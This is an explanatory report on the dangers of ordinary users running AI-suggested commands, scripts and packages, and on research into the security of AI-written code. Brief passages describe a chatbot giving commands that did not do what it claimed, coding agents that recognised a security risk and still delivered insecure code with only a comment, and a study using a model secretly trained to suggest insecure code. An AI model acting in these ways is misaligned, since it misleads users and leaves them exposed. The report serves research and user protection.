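# Risks of running AI-suggested code and commands that the user cannot read

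## What happens when a command or script runs

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude often answer questions about computers by giving the user a command to paste, a small program to save and run, or the name of software to install. In this report, an ordinary user is someone who cannot tell what a command or program will do by reading it. Such a user can still run a command by pasting it and pressing Return. The danger comes partly from AI systems making mistakes in the code and partly from people finding ways to put harmful code into the answer. In both cases, the damage depends on how the operating system treats commands, which is fairly simple and predates AI.

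### Commands and the user's rights

A shell command is a typed instruction that the operating system carries out immediately. People type or paste it into a window called the terminal, and a program called the shell reads the line and starts the tool it names. On a Mac, the window is an app called Terminal, which Apple's *What is Terminal on Mac?* describes as "for advanced users and developers". A script is a file of commands or program code that runs as a whole, so one short line can run several hundred others.

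A command runs with the rights of the logged-in user. If that user can open tax returns, delete wedding photos or read the files where a browser keeps its data, so can the command. macOS requires an extra permission for some folders, including Desktop and Documents, but it grants that permission to the terminal app, and the commands then inherit it. Coding agents, which are AI systems that issue commands and edit files themselves, normally run with the user's rights too. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a manual mode that requires the user's approval before its own file tools touch anything outside the folder where it started. But Anthropic notes in the documentation that a command the user approves "can still write anywhere your user account can".

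Some parts of the system lie outside those rights, and the usual way to reach them is to put the word `sudo`, short for "superuser do", in front of a command. Scripting OS X's *Demystifying root on macOS, Part 2* (2018) gives a harmless example. The command `whoami` prints the name of the current user, in this case "armin", while `sudo whoami` prints "root", the name of the account that can change nearly everything on the machine. Apple's *Enter administrator commands in Terminal on Mac* explains that the user must type their own login password to use `sudo`. Only administrators can do this, but the owner of a home computer usually is one. Apple also warns that a person working as root can make changes that stop the computer from working.

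According to O'Reilly's *sudo*, the system by default asks for the password again only after five minutes have passed between `sudo` commands. A user working through a list of pasted steps may well type the password at the start and never be asked again.

For an ordinary user, a command can be dangerous even if it never asks for a password. The files that most people would hate to lose or have stolen are in their own account, and a command can reach many of them without a password.

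### No Trash and no undo

Deleting a file in the Finder, the Mac's file browser, moves it to the Trash, where it stays until the user empties the Trash. The delete command, `rm`, removes the file immediately, because the command line "has no such safety net," according to Scripting OS X's *Terminal Primer* (2017). The commands for moving and copying files also overwrite any file of the same name at the destination without warning, whereas the Finder asks for confirmation first.

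Windows has the same problem. Microsoft's *del*, the reference page for the Windows delete command, warns that the user can't retrieve a file deleted this way, which is a little too strong as a general rule. Ubuntu's help pages describe recovery after `rm` as possible but difficult, and a recent backup makes it much easier, but there is no undo button. Control-C stops most commands while they are running, as Apple's *Execute commands and run tools in Terminal on Mac* explains, but it doesn't undo what they have already done.

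Punctuation can change which files a command affects. If a command to delete a file named My Important Document.txt has no quotation marks around the name, `rm` receives three names (My, Important and Document.txt) and deletes whichever of those files exist. The shell also replaces wildcards, such as an asterisk that stands for any run of characters, with a list of matching files before the command starts, so the line may not name the files that the command will change.

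Adding `-i` to the delete, move and copy commands prompts the user for confirmation before deleting or overwriting a file, and Unix Tutorial's *rm* suggests a separate `trash` command that keeps files recoverable. But whoever writes the command has to choose these safer options, and an ordinary user leaves that choice to the AI.

### A line that downloads a script and runs it

AI-suggested code reaches a computer in three ways. The user may paste it into a terminal. The user may install a package (ready-made software that a single command downloads and sets up) because the AI recommended it. Or a coding agent may run the command itself, often after a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve the action. These routes can overlap, since an agent can ask to install a package and a single pasted command can install several.

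The command that installs Homebrew, a free tool for installing other software on Macs, is a harmless example of a pasted command. Visitors copy it as a single line from Homebrew's home page. The inner part of the line uses `curl`, a tool that fetches files from web addresses, to download a script from GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The outer part passes the script to `bash`, a shell, which runs it. The script runs as soon as it downloads, without appearing on the screen.

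According to Homebrew's *Installation*, the script lists its steps, waits for the user to confirm them, and then installs the software in a standard folder. iClarified (2026), a site with guides for Apple users, ran it on macOS 27 and found that it also asks for an administrator's password. This behavior is reasonable, but even a careful reader of the line can learn only that it will fetch a file named install.sh from a certain GitHub account and run it. A line that differs only in its address could run a script that asks for no confirmation and copies the user's saved passwords. Homebrew's address also leads to the newest version of the script, so a person who studied the script last month may not have read the one that runs today.

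A web page can place different text on the clipboard from the text it displays, according to Privacy Guides' *macOS 26.4 Brings New Terminal Security Feature to Stop Malicious Commands* (2026), so the command a user sees may not be the one they paste.

Programmers disagree about whether this way of installing software is reckless. The essay *curl to sh* defends it, arguing that users already trust the vendor enough to run its software and hardly any of them will audit that software, so there is no reason to single out the installer. This seems right as a reply to other programmers, but it assumes that the user has chosen a vendor. Someone who pastes a line from a chatbot often hasn't, and is trusting the chatbot about a script that somebody else wrote and can change.

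The standard advice is also hard to follow. A Dartmouth course page tells students never to paste shell commands without understanding them, then has them paste Homebrew's installation command. The instructor qualifies the assurance that Homebrew is safe with "As far as I know." Download-and-run instructions are also spreading to material that AI agents read. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) counts 192 genuine examples under the installation headings of agent add-ons.

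### Installing a package can run its author's code

Packages raise the same difficulty less obviously. They come from registries, which are public stores such as PyPI for Python code and npm for JavaScript. The install command consists of the installer's name, the word "install" and the package's name, and it looks like a request to copy files onto the disk.

Installing a package often runs code that came with it. npm's *scripts*, which covers version 11 and earlier, explains that a package can include scripts that run before and after installation. Until this year, npm ran these scripts automatically, including those of dependencies, the other packages that the requested one needs to work. Python's installer, pip, is similar. Its *Secure installs* page says that the default "involves running arbitrary code from distributions".

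The user's risk depends on the package's format, which the command doesn't show. Many Python packages come ready-built in what is essentially a zip file, and installing one just unpacks it. But Veracode's *Python Package Installation Attacks* describes how, if any direct or indirect dependency exists only as source code, pip has to build it during installation, which can run any code its author included.

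npm has now changed its default. GitHub, which runs npm, called install scripts the "single largest code-execution surface in the npm ecosystem", as The Hacker News' *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default* (2026) reported in June. In July GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced version 12, which no longer runs the scripts of dependencies unless someone has explicitly allowed them. This should break relatively little, since *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (2021) found install scripts in only 2.2% of npm packages. Most of those look innocent, too. The same paper searched them for warning signs, such as commands that download files or read password lists, and turned up 74 packages, of which 11 were malicious.

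npm's new default blocks install scripts, but a package's main code still runs when someone uses the package. *I Know What You Imported Last Summer* (2021) describes this for Python, where a package's opening file runs every time a program imports the package. Users can also let blocked scripts run with an approval command, which GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) tells people to use for packages they trust. An ordinary user whose installation has just failed has no good way to decide whether to trust a package, and will probably ask the chatbot what to type next.

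### Why chatbots answer with commands

This would matter less to ordinary users if the advice they got stayed within ordinary apps. Howard Oakley, who develops Mac utilities and writes about macOS, asked why it doesn't in *Why does AI tell you to use Terminal so much?*, published by The Eclectic Light Company in March 2026. Oakley observes that a person asked how to check a disk will usually suggest Disk Utility, an app with a First Aid feature, while chatbots tend to skip the app and suggest `fsck_apfs`, a command for checking disks.

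Oakley's explanation is that language models are built on text. A command is already text, while a path through menus and buttons is awkward to put into words, and people increasingly show those steps on YouTube instead of writing them down. This sounds plausible, but Oakley doesn't test it. A later post by Oakley, The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2026), gives another possible cause, which is that Apple has been removing the graphical alternatives. Apple dropped Network Utility, an app for diagnosing connections, and advised people to use commands instead. A chatbot may therefore sometimes suggest a command because the Mac no longer has a built-in app for the task.

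When an app can do the same job, a user who runs a command instead gives up the app's safeguards. In the Finder, these include the Trash, a confirmation before one file replaces another, and a warning when someone changes a file name's extension, which determines which app opens the file. The user also understands less of what they are doing, because they can read a button's label but not the command. Oakley complains that AI seldom explains its commands unless asked, leaving people with a list of incomprehensible lines and no idea what was wrong.

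To show that even an expert could be misled, Oakley examined five procedures ChatGPT had suggested for finding out whether a Mac had ever detected malware. All were Terminal commands, though two of the tasks were easy to do without Terminal, and none did what ChatGPT claimed. One searched the system's log for the past 365 days, and ChatGPT said that if it printed nothing, no malware had been removed in the last year. But on the Mac with the longest records available to Oakley, the full log went back about four days. Another command was supposed to confirm that Apple's malware definitions were up to date, but it printed thousands of lines with no dates or version numbers.

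These commands only read information, so they could not have damaged anything directly. The harm would have been false reassurance, which is arguably worse than direct damage for someone who does have malware. The example is a single exchange with one chatbot, so it is not evidence of how often such advice is wrong.

### Error and manipulation

What happened to Oakley was an AI error that nobody caused on purpose. Such errors can also weaken a computer's defences. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) collects risks that chatbot users have reported, including a case in which ChatGPT suggested turning off a security feature and sounded confident enough to persuade a non-expert.

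Manipulation means someone has shaped what the AI produces or what the page displays. Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script* lists websites, chat agents and messages among the channels scammers use to get people to paste harmful commands. In The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac*, Oakley describes one case in which a sponsored search result led to a page at ChatGPT's real web address, with neat instructions and a command that installed malware. This is a form of ClickFix, a fraud that persuades people to run a harmful command themselves, often by presenting it as a fix.

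The distinction between errors and attacks matters because they require different protections. A more accurate model makes fewer errors, but its accuracy doesn't protect users from instructions that a criminal put on a page that looks like the model's answer. Attackers also target whatever is worth stealing, while an error can do damage anywhere. A user who can't read the command has little chance of telling an error from an attack. Sometimes a command involves both, as when an AI model recommends a package that doesn't exist and an attacker then registers the name.

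## How often people run AI code they have not checked

Nobody seems to have measured how often ordinary users run AI code without checking it. The closest evidence concerns vibe coding, which means making software by describing it to an AI and judging the result by running it, with little reading of the code. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term in a February 2025 post, where he wrote, "I 'Accept All' always, I don't read the diffs anymore". (A diff shows which lines have changed.) Karpathy is an expert who could have read the code, unlike the users this report is about.

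### What people say they do

Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 162 people who vibe code, split evenly between non-developers, novices and professionals. They recruited them through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. In January 2026, two screening questions produced a pool of 665 candidates, of whom 386 said they vibe coded. The team invited 260 of them, and 181 responded to the main questionnaire in February. The team dropped 13 unfinished responses and six that took less than four minutes.

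The non-developers had no formal programming training or professional experience but had used AI tools to generate or modify code. Novices had done tutorials, coursework or small projects, and professionals had worked on code for a job or for research. Participants chose their own group. The researchers could match 96 people's screening answers with their answers four weeks later, and 25 of them had changed group. Most of the 25 moved towards the novice category, and only one moved between non-developer and professional, so the comparison between those two groups is fairly reliable.

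The non-developers are the group closest to ordinary users. Nearly half of them never code without AI, and 78% use ChatGPT. About half use vibe coding for small scripts or automation, which often act on a person's own files.

One question was how often people check AI-generated code before using it. About 45% of the professionals said always, which means that more than half don't always check. About 45% of the novices said often. The non-developers' answers were spread across the lower options, and they were the only group in which anyone said never. The paper shows the share who said never only as a bar in a chart. The difference between the groups is statistically significant, but not overwhelmingly so (p = .042 on one test and .013 on another).

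Participants also rated statements about their habits, and the groups look much more alike in these ratings. The table gives each group's median rating, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement, shortened | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs AI code without checking it first | 2 | 2 | 2 | No |
| Tests or reviews it carefully before use | 4 | 4 | 4 | No |
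| Trusts it without fully understanding it | 3.5 | 3 | 3 | No |
| Runs it once to see if it works | 4 | 4 | 4 | No |
| Asks the AI to find or fix its own mistakes | 4 | 4 | 4 | No |
| Reprompts after an error instead of debugging | 4 | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| Sometimes gives up debugging because the code makes no sense to them | 4 | 3 | 2 | Yes |

The typical non-developer claims to review AI code carefully but also admits to giving up on debugging because they can't understand the code. Both answers can be honest if "checking" means something different to a person who can't read code. For many of them, it may mean running the program once to see if it works. That is a reasonable way to check a game or a web page, but not a shell command, because by the time the user sees the result, the command has already deleted or sent whatever it was going to.

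Reprompting means handing an error back to the AI instead of finding the fault oneself. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites an extreme case in which a non-professional pasted 31 error messages in a row as prompts. In a terminal, each reply may be another command, so a user who habitually reprompts can end up running a long series of commands they don't understand to fix the first one.

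Fawzy and colleagues then looked for what explained the differences between groups, using a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. They included the hours people spent vibe coding each week, how long ago they had started, and the hours they spent coding without AI. With those factors in the model, a person's group no longer predicted how often they checked. Each step up the scale for hours spent coding without AI went with about 15% higher odds of checking more often. Neither measure of vibe coding experience had a detectable effect. If this holds up, people don't learn to check AI code just by using more of it.

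Non-developers were about as likely as professionals to agree that AI-generated code is often fragile and can look correct while hiding deeper problems. The researchers describe a "perception-action gap" in which people at every level of experience know in general terms that the code may be bad, but their ability to do something about it depends on experience.

Fawzy and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and it is plausible because people may overstate how careful they are. Their awareness may also be shallow. Someone who has seen a few headlines can agree that AI code is error-prone without imagining that a script could empty a folder. The survey didn't ask about specific dangers such as security holes, where experiments have found misplaced confidence. The lack of a significant difference also doesn't prove that the groups think alike, since the researchers chose the sample size to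 detect medium-sized differences and could have missed smaller ones. But if the gap is real, a general warning that AI makes mistakes won't help non-developers much, because they already believe it and still don't know what to look for.

The survey took its statements from an earlier review by the same team, *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025), which gives the impression that checking is much less common. The review drew 518 passages about how people vibe code from 101 blog posts, forum threads, articles and similar sources. Of the 132 passages about checking, 36% described skipping it, 18% described trusting the code uncritically ("I just trust it works"), 10% described leaving the checking to the AI, and 29% described testing or editing by hand.

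These are shares of passages, not people. One article could supply several passages, and some came from reporters describing what others do. A bigger limitation is that the team looked for sources that showed vibe coding behaviour, such as using the code with minimal or no testing, and excluded accounts of experienced developers who reviewed the code critically and skipped no checks. The collection can therefore show what forms carelessness takes, but not how common it is. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) drew on a broader set of 266 sources and found practices ranging from little or no review to structured testing with human review. The sources differed so much that the researchers left the amount of review out of their basic definition of vibe coding.

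### Whether a beginner's check would find anything

Reading code before running it helps little if the person can't follow it. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this with 32 Northeastern University students who had completed just one programming course, an introductory one.

Each student did five tasks, making 160 task instances. Each task began with a plain description of what a short function in Python should do, with an example. The student wrote down what the function should return for three inputs. The student then saw a function that Code Llama, an AI model from Meta, had written for the same problem, and predicted what it would actually return for the same inputs. Half of the functions had bugs, and the researchers told students that the code's output might differ from the expected output. An attempt succeeded only if all three answers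 were right.

One problem required a function that reverses each word in a list and then sorts the list. The faulty version did this but then reversed every word again, which restored their original spelling. The comments in the code described the extra step, but a student who already knew what the function was for could easily miss it.

Students understood the problem description in 59.3% of task instances but the code in only 32.5%. Even when they understood the description, they failed to understand the code 58% of the time. They also did significantly worse on code with bugs, where careful reading matters most.

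The students struggled partly because they didn't know some of the Python in the code. Eighteen met unfamiliar features, such as a notation with two colons that reverses a word, and 13 were stumped by ready-made functions. Code Llama tended to write compact, professional-style code, while first courses usually teach longer and plainer forms. Seven students had difficulty with basic programming concepts.

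The rest seems to come from misplaced trust. Only three students said they had gone wrong by assuming the code worked as described. Yet 29 of the 32 gave the same wrong answer for the code as for the description at least once, which suggests they were working out what the code was meant to do rather than what it did. Zi and colleagues suspect automation bias, the tendency to believe what a machine produces. They found no sign that students who used AI tools more often did better, which fits the regression in the survey.

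A student could fail to predict a program's exact output and still notice a line that deletes files, so 32.5% is not an estimate of how many dangerous scripts a beginner would catch. The students also came from a single university, and Code Llama is an old model; beginners might find a newer model's code easier or harder to understand. Still, these students had studied Python for a term and knew that the code might be wrong. An ordinary user looking at a pasted command has no such training and often no such warning, so there is little reason to expect them to do better.

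### What people do when researchers watch

Observing people avoids the problem of survey respondents overstating how much they check. In *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding*, Geng, Mulla and colleagues (2025) recorded 19 students who each had an hour to build a budgeting app in Replit, a website where an AI builds software from a description. Of the 1,830 actions the researchers logged, 64% were trying out the app, and only 7.4% involved reading or editing the code or the technical messages it produced. Nine of the ten students from an advanced course read some of the code or messages, compared with four of the nine from an introductory course.

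Replit hides the code by default, which is probably part of why the students did not read more of it. They tested the app instead, but only 26 of their 1,164 interactions with it involved something unusual, such as a negative number or an empty field. They therefore learned whether the app handled an ordinary budget, but very little about what else it might do.

More experienced students take shortcuts too. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computing students with an average of about five years of coding experience built a small web game. Half used a coding agent, and half used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. Students with the agent accepted all of its changes with a single click about 49% of the time, accepted them file by file about 14% of the time, and edited or rejected something 32% of the time.

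The students' later answers suggest that many hadn't taken in much of the code, although clicking "Accept All" doesn't prove that a student read none of it. Students with the agent scored far lower on questions about their own code than those who had to write it with the chatbot's help. Within the agent group, students who accepted changes file by file averaged 78% on these questions, against 62% for those who accepted changes automatically by typing the next request. These groups had only seven and six students, and the careful ones knew more to begin with, so the comparison is weak evidence that careful review causes understanding. Some students said they could see the web page working and felt no need to look further.

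### Tests in finished projects

Checking can also leave traces in the software, most commonly tests, which are pieces of code that run part of a program with known inputs and report whether the results are right. In *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?*, Hora, Montandon and Petrillo (2026) examined 335 GitHub projects that had at least five stars (users' bookmarks) and whose creators describe them as vibe-coded. Of these, 52.8% contained tests, compared with about 90% of popular projects.

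That comparison probably makes vibe coding look worse than it is, because popular projects differ from small new ones in many ways. The researchers also drew a random control group of projects with similar programming languages, ages, and numbers of changes and stars. Only 57.0% of those had tests, which is not significantly more than the 52.8% of vibe-coded projects. However, some of the control projects may also be vibe-coded without being labelled as such, since Hora and colleagues cite an estimate that over 75% of new GitHub projects used coding agents by early 2026.

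The share of vibe-coded projects with tests rose from 18.2% among those started in February and March 2025 to 72.2% among those started in October and November 2026. The researchers say vibe coders may have become more careful, but they also point out that coding agents now often write and run tests without being asked. In that case the user may have read neither the program nor the test, and a test written by an AI can be based on the same misunderstanding as the program it checks. The study didn't assess the quality of the tests.

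A missing test doesn't show that code went unchecked either, because someone may have tried the program thoroughly by hand. This method also can't measure how often people run pasted commands without checking them, because someone who runs one line in a terminal doesn't publish a project afterwards.

### The missing count

No one appears to have published the most important figure, which is the share of ordinary users who paste a chatbot's command into a terminal without knowing what it does. In The Eclectic Light Company's article on why AI suggests Terminal so often, Oakley warns that AI is training unsuspecting users to paste commands blindly. Oakley may well be right, but offers no figures.

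Chatbot companies can't easily tell from their logs how often people run code they haven't checked. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard reports that computer programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages as of June 2025, but this measures what people ask about, not what they do with the answer. It may also miss some relevant requests, since a question about a printer that won't connect can produce a shell command without looking like programming. Users normally run commands in the terminal, a separate program that the chatbot's logs don't cover. A user who comes back with an error message probably ran the command, but one whose command worked may leave the same record as one who never tried it.

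Coding agents record what they run, and their makers can count how often users approve an action, but an approval doesn't show that the user understood the action. Outside researchers often rely on records that developers have made public. For instance, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 11,579 sessions from 1,300 code repositories. Such records are unlikely to include people who have never heard of a repository.

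Surveys of developers have the same limit, because the respondents can read the code they review. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 73.9% of the software practitioners who responded said that they manually review an agent's changes, and *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* cites a study in which 75% said they read every line of AI-generated code. Their answers also concern code more than commands, and a command's effects may never show up in the code. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), researchers have mostly studied code review and the approval of actions separately, so it is unclear whether people who are careful about the first are also careful about the second.

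Research on vibe coding gets closer to ordinary users but still tends to miss them. In *Vibe coding* (2025), Sarkar and Drosos analysed videos of people at work and noted that none showed a non-programmer. The survey by Fawzy and colleagues included non-developers, but they had all said yes when asked whether they vibe code. Of the 665 candidates, 279 said no, and a person who once pasted a line from ChatGPT to fix their Wi-Fi would probably have said no too.

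A direct count would not be especially hard to get. Researchers could give ordinary users a computer with a minor fault and access to a chatbot, then record which commands they run and whether they can say beforehand what each will do. Geng and colleagues did something similar with students and Replit, but this study would need an expendable computer.

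## Experiments on the security of code written with AI help

The risk of skipping checks depends on how good the code is. Researchers have tested the security of code written with AI help mostly by giving some people an AI assistant and others none, then looking for weaknesses in each group's code that an attacker could exploit.

### Two early studies

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, analysed the work of 47 people, two-thirds of them undergraduates and 15% professionals. They gave 33 of them an assistant based on codex-davinci-002, an OpenAI model now long out of date. The other 14 had only the internet. Everyone had up to two hours for a set of short programming tasks. The analysis covered five of these: encrypting text, signing a message, opening files only from a permitted folder, adding a student to a database, and writing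 a number with commas in it.

People with the assistant gave insecure answers more often on every task except the last, where the results were mixed. In the database task, the program has to put a name that somebody has typed into a database command. If it inserts the text directly, a visitor can type something that the database will treat as a further command, which is called SQL injection. The assistant often suggested code that did this. Twelve of the 33 people with the assistant submitted an answer with this weakness, compared with one of the 14 people without the assistant. On the encryption task, people with the assistant were also more likely to use trivial ciphers, such as swapping each letter for another.

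Only these two differences were clearly statistically significant, which isn't surprising with 14 people in the comparison group. But on all five tasks, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it rated theirs. Within the assistant group, those whose file-opening code was insecure trusted the AI far more than those who got it right (3.9 against 1.3 on the survey's scale).

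Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, ran a similar experiment and found little or no effect. They had 58 students write a program that keeps a shopping list, half of them with an AI assistant. Three of the researchers then spent 66 person-hours reading all the code together. They tested whether the assistant raised the number of severe weaknesses per line of code by more than 10%, which was the largest increase they would accept and a margin borrowed from medical trials. They could rule out an increase that large in the functions (the separate parts of the program) that compiled, meaning that the computer could turn them into something it can run. For functions that also passed basic tests, the result just missed significance (p = .06). On average, the group with the assistant had fewer severe weaknesses per line.

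The studies differ in nearly everything that could affect the answer.

| | Perry and colleagues | Sandoval and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People with and without AI | 33 and 14 | 29 and 29 |
| Task | Five short, unrelated problems | One program with 11 functions to write |
| Language | Python, JavaScript and C | C |
| Time | Up to two hours | Two weeks |
| Assistant | Answers questions in a separate window | Suggests the next few lines as the person types |
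| Main measure | Share of answers that are insecure | Weaknesses per line of working code |

The programming language probably matters most. In C, the programmer manages the computer's memory by hand, and nearly everyone makes mistakes. The students averaged about two severe weaknesses per compiling function with or without AI help. Looking back in *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?*, Sandoval (2026) points out that such a high error rate can hide the difference between the groups, and that the result could reverse for websites. This fits the results of Perry and colleagues, whose only task in C was also the only one where they saw no large difference in security.

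The tasks also differed in the knowledge and care they required. Encrypting text or adding a name to a database safely depends on knowing a rule, which a person may come across when searching the internet. Perry and colleagues noticed that the assistant often chose software libraries whose own documentation warns that they are insecure, and someone who copies the answer may never see that warning. The shopping list task required constant care, and the assistant didn't make the students much more or less careful.

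The comparison also depends on whether weaknesses are counted per function, per line or in total. Students with the assistant produced 204 compiling functions containing 451 severe weaknesses, and students without it produced 139 containing 290. The two groups had similar rates per function, and the assisted group did slightly better per line, but its total was over 50% higher because it produced more working code. Counting per line is a fair way to test whether AI writes worse code than people do, but if AI mainly leads people to make more software, the total is arguably what matters.

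### Professionals with a newer assistant

*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, July 2026) reports an experiment in which 44 professional developers worked with security interfaces, the ready-made functions a program uses for jobs such as encrypting a connection. Each developer did one task with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that works inside the programmer's editor, and another without AI. One task was to connect securely to a server, and the other was to finish an app that, with the user's permission, counts the unread messages in a Gmail inbox. All the developers were told that the researchers would judge the security of their code.

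Of the 22 developers who had Copilot, 20 got the Gmail app to work, in 23 minutes on average, compared with 10 of the 22 without it, who averaged 62 minutes. But no solution to either task was fully secure, with or without AI.

The connection task shows that a program can work and still be insecure. A server proves its identity with a certificate, and the program should check that the certificate is genuine and that it belongs to the intended server. None of the 44 programs made the second check. An attacker positioned between the program and the server could therefore present a genuine certificate for another site and read everything sent between them. The program connects whether or not an attacker is present, so a developer who tries it out sees it succeed.

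Most of the developers were still confident that their code was secure. Only four of the 44 disagreed that they had solved the connection task securely, and only seven disagreed for the Gmail task. Copilot had no statistically significant effect on these answers, so AI alone doesn't explain the overconfidence.

To count as "fully secure," code had to avoid every misuse on the researchers' list, which included leaving out some recommended extra protections. No one met this strict standard, so it can't show which group did better. Copilot was running on GPT-4o, which is old by the standards of late 2026.

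The researchers then tested a remedy that ordinary users could try. They reopened 38 of the developers' conversations with Copilot and asked it to review the code and improve it according to good security practice. Copilot corrected 13 of 14 cases of outdated or unspecified encryption standards and 42% of the missing certificate checks, but on the Gmail task it never mentioned three of the problems. Asking for a review is evidently worth doing, but a person who can't read the code can't tell what the review missed.

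Few people think to ask AI for secure code. Only two of the 44 developers deliberately raised security with Copilot. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, watched professional engineers work with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none put a security requirement in their first request, though some had just described the relevant danger in an interview. Doubting AI doesn't seem to be enough to protect people either. Park, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Aware but Unprepared*, surveyed 61 students in a security class, half of whom said they distrusted the security of AI-written code. The researchers then gave students a model they had secretly trained to suggest insecure code. The suggestions ran without errors, and over 95% of the students accepted them.

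### Scripts for office work

All of those people could program. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (July 2026), Kahn and Hastings tried to find out what an office worker who can't program would get. They reported giving the same three requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, a general chatbot separate from GitHub Copilot. They asked for one script to collect product names and prices from a web page, one to send personalised emails to a list of people, and one to sort new files into folders. They then used Claude Code to review the nine resulting scripts.

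The review found 45 weaknesses, with at least one in every script. Removing duplicates left 17 types. ChatGPT's scripts had 13 of these types, Copilot's 14 and Gemini's 12, and nine types appeared in all three tools' scripts. In the email scripts, for example, text in the list of recipients could alter the message or redirect it. That is harmless if the user typed the list, but not if the names came from a public sign-up form. The file sorters would move files to any location named in their settings file, so someone who could edit the settings could choose where the files went. The page collectors would fetch any address they received, including pages on a company's internal network.

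Kahn and Hastings conclude that organisations should ask whether to use such scripts without review at all, rather than which model to trust. That may be right, but their numbers are weaker evidence for it than they look. They told Claude Code to list at most five problems per script, and it listed 45 across nine scripts, so every script reached the limit. Each chatbot could score at most 15, so it is unsurprising that all three scored about the same. No person confirmed the findings, and a few of them, such as leftover code that never runs, are more untidy than dangerous. Each chatbot had only one attempt at each script.

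The requests weren't very typical of people who can't program, either. They specified the Python version, two software libraries for reading web pages, and the file that should hold the email password. Such a user would more likely ask for something that emails everyone on a spreadsheet, and might get different code.

### An app that never checks whose record it is

An attacker can exploit most of the weaknesses in those scripts only with access to the user's files or lists. Anyone can access a website, and one mistake is particularly common there.

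Suppose a piano teacher asks an AI to build a site where parents can log in to see their child's lessons and what they owe. The database has one row for each family, with a name, address, phone number and balance. When a parent opens the page, the browser requests a family's record, such as the one for family 12, and displays it. Before sending the record, the database or a program in front of it should check that the person is logged in as family 12, and refuse the request if not. The flawed version doesn't make this check.

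Browsers let visitors see the requests that a page sends. A parent can resend one with a different number and get another family's address, or request every family's at once. In many apps the visitor doesn't need an account, because the login screen only controls which page appears, and the database returns data to anyone who sends a request.

The teacher won't discover this by using the site. Logging in as family 12 or family 13 shows the right record, because the site's pages never request any other. The flawed version behaves differently from the safe one only when someone sends a request that the site's pages don't generate.

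Trial and error on the running site never reveals a missing check, but it does reveal one that is too strict, because parents get an error and complain. The teacher then gives the error to the AI, as the non-developers in the survey by Fawzy and colleagues usually do, and the quickest way to remove the error may be to loosen the check.

Deng, Fan and Meng measured how common security flaws are in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026). They collected 9,041 GitHub projects in which coding agents had written at least 90% of the code, and examined a random sample of 200 that were live on the web. AI tools audited each app four times, another AI agent tested the suspected flaws with harmless requests, and a flaw counted only if two of the researchers agreed on it. They found at least one flaw in 182 of the 200 apps. The most common category, missing or incomplete checks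 on who may see or do what, appeared in 64% of them.

Of the 1,186 flaws, 55.5% broke a rule that safe software has to follow but that nobody had mentioned in the request, such as checking permissions on the server. The researchers note that these rules often don't affect what the user sees. Another 8.4% came from fixing a visible error by weakening a protection. In one app, the fix for a login error added an extra way to log in, with a password written into the code.

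They also tested whether a newer model would repeat the mistakes. They chose 70 of the flaws, returned each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked for the same feature again. Given a short request like one a non-expert would write, GPT-5.6-Terra, a mid-sized OpenAI model, reintroduced the flaw in 25.7% of 210 attempts. The test used only tasks that had already led to a flaw, so the figure doesn't mean that a quarter of everything the model builds is insecure.

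The wording of the request had a large effect. Asking for production-ready code cut the rate to 11.0%, and giving the agent a set of security instructions cut it to 11.9%. A detailed, technical request raised it to 45.7%, apparently because the agent followed the specification more literally and used less judgement. An ordinary user's plain request may therefore be safer than an expert-sounding one copied from somewhere. A stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, did no better than Terra, with a rate of 26.2%.

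Across all versions of the experiment, in about a fifth of the attempts that brought a flaw back, the agent had explicitly recognised the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway. Often it left a warning or a comment in the code instead of a fix, and someone who doesn't read code won't find the comment.

### Exposed data in Lovable apps and Moltbook

Lovable is a website where people build apps by describing them to an AI. Many of these apps store their data with Supabase, an online database service that any visitor's browser can contact directly. To keep the data safe, Supabase relies on the owner to set rules, called row-level security, for which rows of a table each visitor may read or change. Without those rules, the database is open to any visitor, like the piano teacher's.

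*Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) is the discoverers' own account of what happened when the rules were missing. On March 20, 2025, Palmer looked at Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turned LinkedIn profiles into web pages. A small change to one of its requests returned the whole table of users, including about 500 email addresses. Palmer and a colleague, Kody Low, then wrote a program to try the same thing on 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase. It worked on 170 of them, or 10.3%. The true share may have been higher, since the program checked only home pages and never logged in.

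The weakness mainly exposed the apps' users, who may not have known that an AI had written the software. Palmer and Low could reach their names, phone numbers and payment details, among other data. An engineer at the software company Palantir found the same weakness independently in April and extracted people's home addresses and the amounts they owed. The apps' builders were also at risk, because some databases gave out the secret keys for services they paid for, and a stranger could use those keys at the builders' expense. On Linkable, Palmer could also add a record marked as paid without paying. Palmer's account doesn't describe any thefts by criminals, and nobody seems to know how many people lost anything because of the exposure.

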